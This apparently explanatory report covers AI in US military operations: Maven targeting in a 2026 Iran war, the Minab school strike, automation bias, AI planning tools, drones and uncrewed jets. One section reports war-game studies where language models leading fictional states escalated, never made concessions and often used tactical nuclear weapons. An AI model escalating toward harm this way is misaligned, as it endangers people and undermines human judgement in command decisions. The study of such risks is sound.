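The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised CJADC2 in April 2025. According to CSIS, the GAO found that the DoD still lacked a framework to guide the work and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's efforts, restrictive rules hindered data sharing, and staff knew little about what others had learned from experiments. Feinberg's order gives Maven an owner and steadier funding but doesn't set the missing goals. Until it has them, the DoD can count users and connected sensors for years without knowing whether it is closer to what it wanted.

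### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, cites Reuters as reporting that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

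More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages at least one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Software can't have been the only reason for the increase, since the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach. Central Command had also reviewed targets before the war, so its staff may have had weeks to study many of the sites hit on the first day.

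The pace later fell. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

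Yet the war was still going on in late November. Iran continued to attack US forces in the region, and very few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Targeting software is meant to find and process targets, and Maven did that. The people who started the war, not the software, were responsible for judging whether hitting those targets would make Iran give in, but a system that makes targets easy to count also makes it tempting to measure success by the count.

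### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Parents told reporters the school announced its closure half an hour or less before the strike, so many families had not arrived to collect their children. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area.

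Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger (Airwars, 2026). Its upper estimate is 168 (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). In April, the Minab county prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child, and said this replaced an earlier figure of 168. Several early Western reports put the death toll at 175 or more.

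An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. CNN's sources said that the first two stages of damage assessment, completed within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible. In public, Cooper has gone no further than testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The missile probably hit the building it was aimed at. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The White House called the council's work "unserious nonsense" and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, but neither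 response included another explanation of why the missile hit the school.

The planners were working from old records in US databases, which still listed the site as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes there and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the site several times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder summarises these details from a Los Angeles Times report and adds, citing the New York Times, that the pictures the planners used were seven years old.

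The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. The DIA is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The military had reason to know about these problems, because some of its target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

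An additional, optional check called "target vetting" might have caught the error. Under US targeting doctrine, commanders can ask analysts to examine the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it at Minab. An analyst who compared new satellite pictures with old ones would have had a good chance of seeing the problem. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the newer pictures showed added walls and a separate entrance, and that there was a fair amount of public information about the school.

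By then the DoD had also cut much of the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, begun in 2022, called for deeper planning before an attack, including up-to-date maps of where civilians were. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Whether it would have saved this school is less clear, because the entry for Minab stayed wrong throughout the programme's three years. Still, a planner with a map of nearby civilians is more likely to notice 264 pupils.

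The official inquiry has been slow and secret. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, CNN reported, but as of early July no one had ordered the third stage of damage assessment. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, but one of CNN's sources said both could have happened at once. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used it. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them as of 26 November.

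### How much of the blame belongs to AI

The first explanations did not involve AI. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cited a New York Times report that the military's inquiry would probably blame old data, and Semafor's sources blamed people. There is a good case for this view, because the wrong entry was years older than the use of language models in targeting, and US forces had made similar mistakes without them. Crootof (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, cites a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan and a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children.

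Later reports described a larger role for AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By late November, O'Connor had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes given in the press, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. If Maven took the site from the official database and ranked it highly, the data were wrong and the software also recommended a school. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but carried it into decisions very quickly, with fewer opportunities to verify it.

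The main disagreement is whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. People had reviewed the site several times at a peacetime pace and missed it, which suggests that more time alone would not have helped. But those reviewers were not about to fire a missile at the site, and a planner with an extra hour might have checked a recent image. Maven's records could probably settle this, because they should show who looked at the target, for how long, and whether the screen displayed the age of the imagery. Without those records, no one can be certain that AI caused the strike or that it played no part.

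### Automation bias, and the case for the software

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

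In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, about two thirds of its users took it, even though instruments they had been told were fully reliable contradicted it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and those who knew a lot were less inclined to.

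In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet over Iraq, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew had accepted the classification.

Students and members of the public aren't trained targeting officers, and no similar experiment on Maven's users appears to have been published. But Maven's users do work in conditions that make the bias worse. Most of the suggestions they see are presumably reasonable, so they get used to agreeing, and they work under time pressure. Opinio Juris cites reports from the war in Gaza that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control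 of decisions made with AI.

Faster targeting does not reduce the duty to verify targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever technology they use. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, so it seems that an army that saves hours on paperwork can't then claim it had no time to look at a recent photograph.

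Supporters of Maven argue that it reduces error. Probasco describes the old process as manual and full of chances for mistakes, from collecting the data to matching the weapon with the target, and mistakes in retyping coordinates may well have killed people. CSIS goes further and writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, because users can validate the AI's labels in the same window. That feature makes a check possible, but research on automation bias calls into question how well people perform it at speed.

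Even if the software makes each strike more reliable, the total harm may rise. Suppose that staff used to hit 100 targets a day with a 2% error rate, which meant two wrong strikes a day. If Maven halves the error rate but lets them hit 1,000 targets a day, there will be ten wrong strikes a day. The error rate would have to fall tenfold to keep the number at two, and nobody has published evidence of a fall anywhere near that large.

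The best argument for AI here is for a different use, rechecking sites already on a target list. A program could do the tedious work of comparing every site with recent satellite images and public maps each week, and flag those that no longer match. People had years to do this for Minab and didn't. The Yeshiva World, drawing on Bloomberg, reported in September in *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir had since moved in this direction, with dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts to judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information and must update their target information more thoroughly before a strike.

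These changes are sensible, and most would have been possible before the war, but they leave the old database in place. Maven cannot correct entries in it, so an analyst has to act on each flag. If the analyst doesn't, the same wrong entry can mislead the next planner. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State Department and the DoD on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because then no one can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

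## AI in campaign planning and war games

Besides choosing targets, staff officers planning a campaign have to work out what the attacks should achieve, which forces to use, how to supply them and how the enemy might respond. Language models can now help with much of this work, and the Air Force has timed AI tools against trained crews. When researchers put models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis, the models often escalated it.

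### How a staff turns an order into a plan

Suppose the president orders Pacific Command to keep a sea lane open to merchant ships. Its staff start with mission analysis. They list the tasks the order requires, including unstated ones such as refuelling the escorts. They count the available forces, note limits such as a neighbour's closed airspace, and record their assumptions about the enemy.

Next they draft several courses of action, or outline plans. One might be to protect the ships in convoys, and another to destroy the enemy's missile sites first. A workable plan must achieve the aim with the forces, fuel and time available.

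The staff then test each plan in a war game. Some officers play the US side and others the enemy, taking turns to move and respond, and umpires decide the result of each clash. The staff may discover, for instance, that the escorts run out of missiles on the fourth day. They compare the remaining plans for risk, speed and likely losses, and recommend one. Once the commander has chosen a plan, the staff write the detailed orders.

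Language models can search and summarise documents for mission analysis and draft courses of action. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, would start with the "running estimate", the up-to-date judgement that each staff section keeps of its own area, such as fuel. Software can revise an estimate whenever a report comes in, so they expect headquarters to need fewer people, who could disperse and hide more easily. They also warn that a staff cut too far may not cope if it loses its network or a section chief during a crisis.

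War games also need a simulation to calculate how far aircraft can fly and how many missiles get through, using rules and probabilities that people have entered. Language models can write the scenario files and play the commanders, which lets a staff run a game hundreds of times instead of once, but every run will repeat any wrong assumption in the simulation. If each interceptor is assumed to have an 80% chance of hitting a missile, firing two at each missile will let 4% through. If the real chance is 60%, 16% will get through, four times as many.

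In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examined COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action, and warned against relying too much on what can be measured when comparing plans. Gallitelli cited Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who used counts of enemy dead to judge progress in Vietnam.

### What three programmes had delivered by late 2026

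Thunderforge is the furthest along. The Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI the contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, according to Defense One (2025). The first users were to be Pacific Command (then called Indo-Pacific Command) and European Command, which wanted help developing campaigns and dividing resources across a region. Both now use it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item. Specialists used to spend weeks coding a simulation scenario, and Thunderforge's AI agents reportedly build one in hours.

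The main evidence that Thunderforge works is a single figure, which Scale AI advertises in the title of a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. In *Media Monitor*'s account, the figure covers only mission analysis, one part of planning, which teams finished 36% faster than control groups with output at least as good. If mission analysis takes a quarter of planning time, that would shorten planning as a whole by only 9%. A test with control groups is better than most of the evidence in this field, but the account identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization" and doesn't give the number of teams or explain how their work was graded.

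The CDAO launched Agent Network, a newer system, on 25 June 2026 with Pacific, Southern and European Commands. It is meant to give commanders options within seconds, while people still decide on targets. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reported that the system "will undergo" testing and operational evaluation, so the launch came before the main tests. No results were public as of early December.

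Ender's Foundry, the project for AI-based simulation, has no published results either, but the Air Force's plans suggest what such a project might produce. In November 2025 it asked companies for war games in which AI agents represent "every entity" and can play against each other, against people or alongside them. A year later this was still a plan. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reported that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, intends to use AI for both the US side and the enemy. Niewood said planners don't really know how to include the "fog of war", the confusion of real fighting, and suggested that AI "personas" of commanders might help.

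### The DASH experiments

The best public measurements come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which are two-week experiments in Las Vegas. The experiments cover much smaller problems than a campaign, such as how to strike a set of targets or where to send aircraft whose base has been damaged. In the second and third experiments, six companies and one military team built tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of crews working without AI.

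| Experiment | Task | Crews without AI | AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Suggest what could be done about a target | No time published | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some AI plans would not have worked |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

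The AI's failures in DASH 2 were subtle. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports Major General Robert Claude as saying that the tools made mistakes such as not allowing for the right sensor in certain weather. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, describes the tools' accuracy as "on par" with people's. The two accounts can both be true, since people also produce plans that don't work. The official account adds that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

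Speed makes such errors harder to catch. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be wrong, and checking all 6,000 at 30 seconds each would take one person 50 hours. In practice a crew would look only at the software's few highest-ranked solutions, so the ranking matters more than the number of options.

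The impressive 97% in DASH 3 can't fairly be compared with the human crews' 48%, because it is the best tool's score, while the 48% covers the crews in general. The Air Force's account gives no scores for the other tools or the best crew. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The winning company had cleaned up all the data beforehand. Most of the crews had trained for air operations but faced unfamiliar problems in space, at sea and in electronic warfare, with about 20 pages of new material to remember. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

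The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand, as Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This made DASH 3 a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake the tools had made in DASH 2.

Later experiments have combined the tools. In May 2026 crews used software for all three tasks at once, and one captain's impression was that the team could finish five or six assignments in the time it had needed for one (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The Air Force's account of another experiment, published in September, does not report what share of plans were workable, so the figures from DASH 3 remain the latest.

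### Models in charge of imaginary countries

DASH tools plan attacks that someone has already decided to carry out. Researchers have also tested how language models decide whether to attack.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of language models in war games. In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing each turn from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a full nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated, even when the game began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with a version of GPT-4 that had not had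 the usual safety training. These models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

It also had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, working in teams, and to OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour depended heavily on the model and on how the researchers set up the game. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with each other far too easily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. That is a bad sign for Niewood's commander personas, though newer models may well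 play a role better.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The 21 games covered seven kinds of crisis, and in each game two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions included diplomatic concessions, conventional attacks and, at the most extreme, nuclear attacks on the enemy's capital and cities.

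At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model ever chose to give ground, however badly it was losing, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. A deadline changed their behaviour considerably. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a time limit, but it won three quarters of the games with one, mostly by escalating sharply near the end.

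### What these games can and cannot predict

Critics object that such games invite escalation. Ten of Payne's 30 actions involve nuclear weapons, and a model that must be ahead on a known last turn has a strong reason to gamble. It also risks nothing, since nobody dies and it may well detect that the crisis is invented. This is a good objection to treating 95% as a forecast, but it doesn't fully explain why the models never made concessions, which were also available. Human players also know that nobody will die, yet they tend to behave differently. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied US war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who took part were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's study had no human players, however, so it can't show how people would have acted in the same games.

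A second objection is that no state, as far as anyone knows, lets a language model decide whether to go to war, but a model can influence that decision without making it. If a tool offers a commander four options and all four are attacks, the commander still chooses, but from a narrow range. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, add that commanders develop judgement through practice, and lose that practice if they leave the thinking to software, and that staffs who all use the same models will tend to miss the same things. None of the three studies compared the decisions of similar staffs facing the same crisis with and without a model's help, which could show how much the advice matters.

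The results matter most directly for war games, where the Air Force wants AI to play the enemy. If the simulated enemy never backs down, every plan that relies on deterrence or negotiation will fail in the game, and staff will learn to prefer more violent plans. Payne thinks AI simulations can be a powerful tool for studying strategy, but only if researchers first calibrate them against known human behaviour. Calibrating a simulation of China will be difficult because the country has not fought a major war for decades, so there is little recent behaviour to compare with.

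### Human control of nuclear weapons

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and US policy is to keep that decision under human control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control any decision to use them, though the agreement is not legally binding. A month later Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which says AI must not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision.

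This policy rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself but allows AI that sorts warning data or summarises the options, and the military wants such help. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decisions but must never make them. Helping with a decision is hardest to separate from making it in an emergency, when the president would have little chance to check the data behind a summary. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and after detection and briefing the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

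## Drones, uncrewed aircraft and swarms

AI can steer a drone and sometimes choose what it hits, whereas targeting and planning software advises people, who then act. US forces want this autonomy mainly because an enemy can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and because one person cannot steer dozens of drones at once. Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried to field thousands of cheap drones and has fallen well short, but it awarded production contracts for its costlier uncrewed jets ahead of schedule.

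### Remote control, automation and autonomy

An uncrewed vehicle has to sense its surroundings, work out where it is, plan a route, recognise objects and act on what it finds. Under remote control, a person makes each choice over a radio link or a cable. An automated function follows steps fixed in advance, while an autonomous function selects steps towards a goal depending on what the sensors pick up.

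| Function | Remote control | Automation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pilot points the camera | Camera sweeps in a fixed pattern | Software points the camera where it needs more detail |
| Finding position | Pilot recognises landmarks on the video | Receiver reads off satellite coordinates | Software compares several sources and drops any that looks false |
| Planning a route | Pilot steers | Drone follows points entered before take-off | Software finds a new route when a threat appears |
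| Recognising objects | Pilot judges from the video | Seeker homes in on one preset signal, such as a radar's frequency | Trained model labels objects and ranks them |
| Acting | Pilot releases the weapon | Weapon drops at preset coordinates | Software decides what to attack and when |

Most drones mix the columns, so calling a whole vehicle "autonomous" is not very informative.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

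Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A cheap transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). The usual fallback is inertial navigation, in which a computer adds up measured accelerations to get speed and position. Small errors grow quickly, because a constant error *a* in the measured acceleration puts the position out by ½*at*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, plausible for a cheap sensor, a drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

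Software can correct this drift by matching the camera's view of the ground against stored satellite pictures. Each match resets the estimated position. The method works badly over open sea, fresh snow or fog.

Once a drone has determined its position, planning a route is comparatively easy. Software divides the map into cells, gives each cell a penalty for distance, fuel and exposure to enemy radar, and searches for the route with the lowest total penalty. When a new radar switches on, the software raises the penalty for the cells around it and searches again.

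The control link is harder to protect. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jamming reaches the drone 400 times stronger than the pilot's commands. Defenders usually place jammers near likely targets, so the link tends to fail as the drone arrives.

Russia and Ukraine both use drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers can't affect the cable, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Another way to deal with jamming is to let software finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video while the radio link still works, and tracking software keeps the drone pointed at it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%.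 Her figures don't come from a controlled trial, but if they are right, the software pays for itself even if it doubles the drone's price, because an army needs six or seven drones for each hit at a 15% success rate and about 1.3 at 75%.

With this method, a person still chooses the target. A fully autonomous drone would choose the target itself and, like any detector, would miss some targets and mistake other things for targets. If it had no communications link, nobody could call it off. DoD Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most such weapons before the armed forces can use them.

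### How a swarm divides its work

A hundred drones flying preset routes, as in a light show, are not a swarm in the military sense. Drones in a swarm share information, divide the work among themselves and divide it again when something changes. One common method is an auction. Suppose that three drones have to search three areas, and each drone bids its travel time in minutes:

| | North | River | South |
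|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Drone B | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Drone C | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Under the simplest rule, the lowest bid wins, and the auction continues with the drones and areas that remain. Drone A wins the north with a bid of 4 minutes. The lowest remaining bid is C's 7 minutes for the south, so B has to take the river, which is 12 minutes away. The three drones fly for 23 minutes in total, and the last search starts after 12 minutes.

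They can do better if A doesn't take its nearest area. With A at the river (6), B in the north (5) and C in the south (7), the total falls to 18 minutes and the last search starts after 7. The simple auction misses this because it doesn't account for how A's choice delays B. Three drones have only six possible assignments, so a computer can check them all. Ten drones have more than 3.6 million, but standard algorithms find the best one without checking them all, so this calculation is not what limits swarms.

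The bigger problem is the radio link, since each drone has to receive the others' bids. If jamming isolates drone B, drones A and C can still exchange bids and take the north and the south. B receives no bids and flies to its own nearest area, which is also the north, so two drones search the same place and none searches the river. Designers can give each drone a fallback task before launch, so that B goes to the river whenever it loses contact, but this makes the swarm less able to adapt.

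Swarms in combat have so far been small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with one scout drone and two bombers. The Pentagon's tests have been similarly small. Swarm Forge's January test used only four drones, and no results from its larger June event are public. DARPA has tried four ground robots that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. These are decent evidence that a handful of machines can coordinate, but they don't show that hundreds of drones of different makes could do so under heavy jamming, as they would probably have to in a war with China.

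### Replicator and its successors

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023 to counter China's larger forces by fielding "multiple thousands" of drones within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to current and former officials cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is classified.

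Officials described Replicator's results generously. Hegseth testified in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, as Responsible Statecraft reported. That statement could be true even if very few had been delivered. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, pointed to thousands more drones on contract and called the result "sort of, mission accomplished", according to Aviation Today (2025). Supporters quoted by The Washington Times (2025) argue that Replicator's main value was in changing how the Pentagon buys such systems. They may be right, but secrecy makes the claim hard to check. The Congressional Research Service noted that some members of Congress had trouble getting information about the programme.

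The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity. Officials had also struggled to find software that could direct drones from different makers. Money and time can solve late deliveries, but the software problem could get worse as the number of drones grows.

In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that the whole Replicator portfolio had moved to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. Most of the group's requested budget for fiscal 2027 depends on the reconciliation bill, which Congress seems unlikely to pass. There appears to be no public count of the drones the group has fielded.

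Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that a further reorganisation would put a single manager in charge of small drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems and the swarm software that guides them. The largest programmes, including the Air Force's uncrewed jets, stayed with the services. At the end of September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for it. Two weeks later the military presented Task Force Easy, which is meant to help forces adapt drone technology faster (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*).

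Hegseth justified the command by arguing that the war in Ukraine shows no single type of drone wins a war, so an army needs a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). This is a good reading of the war, because a new radio or jammer may be useful for only a few weeks. But Ukraine adapts quickly because front-line units deal directly with the workshops that supply them. Project Agincourt is supposed to create similar links. The repeated changes of office may well slow progress in the meantime, because suppliers have to work out each time who is buying.

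### Cheap attack drones

The Pentagon's main effort to buy small attack drones is the Drone Dominance Program. Its December 2025 plan had four rounds. In the first, 12 companies would build 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each. In the last, five companies would build 150,000 at about $2,300 each, for a round total of $345 million. A common supply of warheads should help, since otherwise each drone design would need its own. In June 2026 the Pentagon included Northrop Grumman and several start-ups in its list of preferred suppliers of low-cost payloads that fit any drone design, according to *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026).

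Most drones of this class are flown by a pilot wearing video goggles and use very little AI. They can be good value even if most of them fail. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small pilot-flown drones did not reach their targets. It also found that drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. If a drone costs $5,000 and only 30% reach their targets, each one that does costs about $17,000, far less than a guided missile.

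US forces first used a larger type of drone, LUCAS, in combat on 28 February 2026, during the Iran war. LUCAS is an American long-range attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, and it costs about $35,000. No public figures show how many reached their targets. Iran's drones did serious harm, and one killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, more than 100 times as much as a LUCAS, so a defender who fires Patriots at such drones can run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones, even if every drone is shot down.

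### The X-62A against a human pilot

Cheap drones mostly fly straight at a target, but a fighter has to respond to an opponent who is also manoeuvring. In September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force tested whether AI could do this in a real aircraft. AI flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified to be controlled by experimental software, in a test dogfight over California against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16.

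The developers had trained the AI by reinforcement learning. It flew a very large number of simulated fights, and a scoring rule strengthened behaviour that gained an advantage. An earlier program of this kind had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator in 2020, but mistakes that would kill people in the air are harmless in a simulator. The team therefore began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes, in which the jets came within about 600 metres of each other at 1,900 kilometres per hour. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the fights.

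The trials tested whether software trained in simulation could control a real jet, follow safety rules and be revised quickly. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights, although such changes often take months. The Air Force has not published who won, so the trials do not show whether the AI fights better than a person. The AI did not have to find its opponent, because the X-62A carried no combat radar at the time. It faced one aircraft at close range and without live weapons, whereas modern fighters try to fire from far beyond the pilot's sight.

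In November 2026 uncrewed jets flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Their software came from Shield AI, which in 2021 bought the company that won the simulator contest.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Those jets were prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which carry missiles, sensors or jammers alongside crewed fighters. The fighter's pilot assigns a task, and software flies the CCA. In June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44 (the prototypes' names start with a Y). The cost is classified, but officials say the aircraft meet the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35, or less than about $30 million,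 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

The Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. A government-owned technical standard is meant to let any approved supplier's software run on either aircraft. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives crews what they need in combat. Buying the software separately is probably the Pentagon's best answer to the software trouble Replicator had, because it can replace poor software without replacing the aircraft.

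The flight tests have gone fairly well, with one serious failure. On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, so the fault was in basic flight control rather than in any combat function. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), and flights resumed on 21 May after a software fix.

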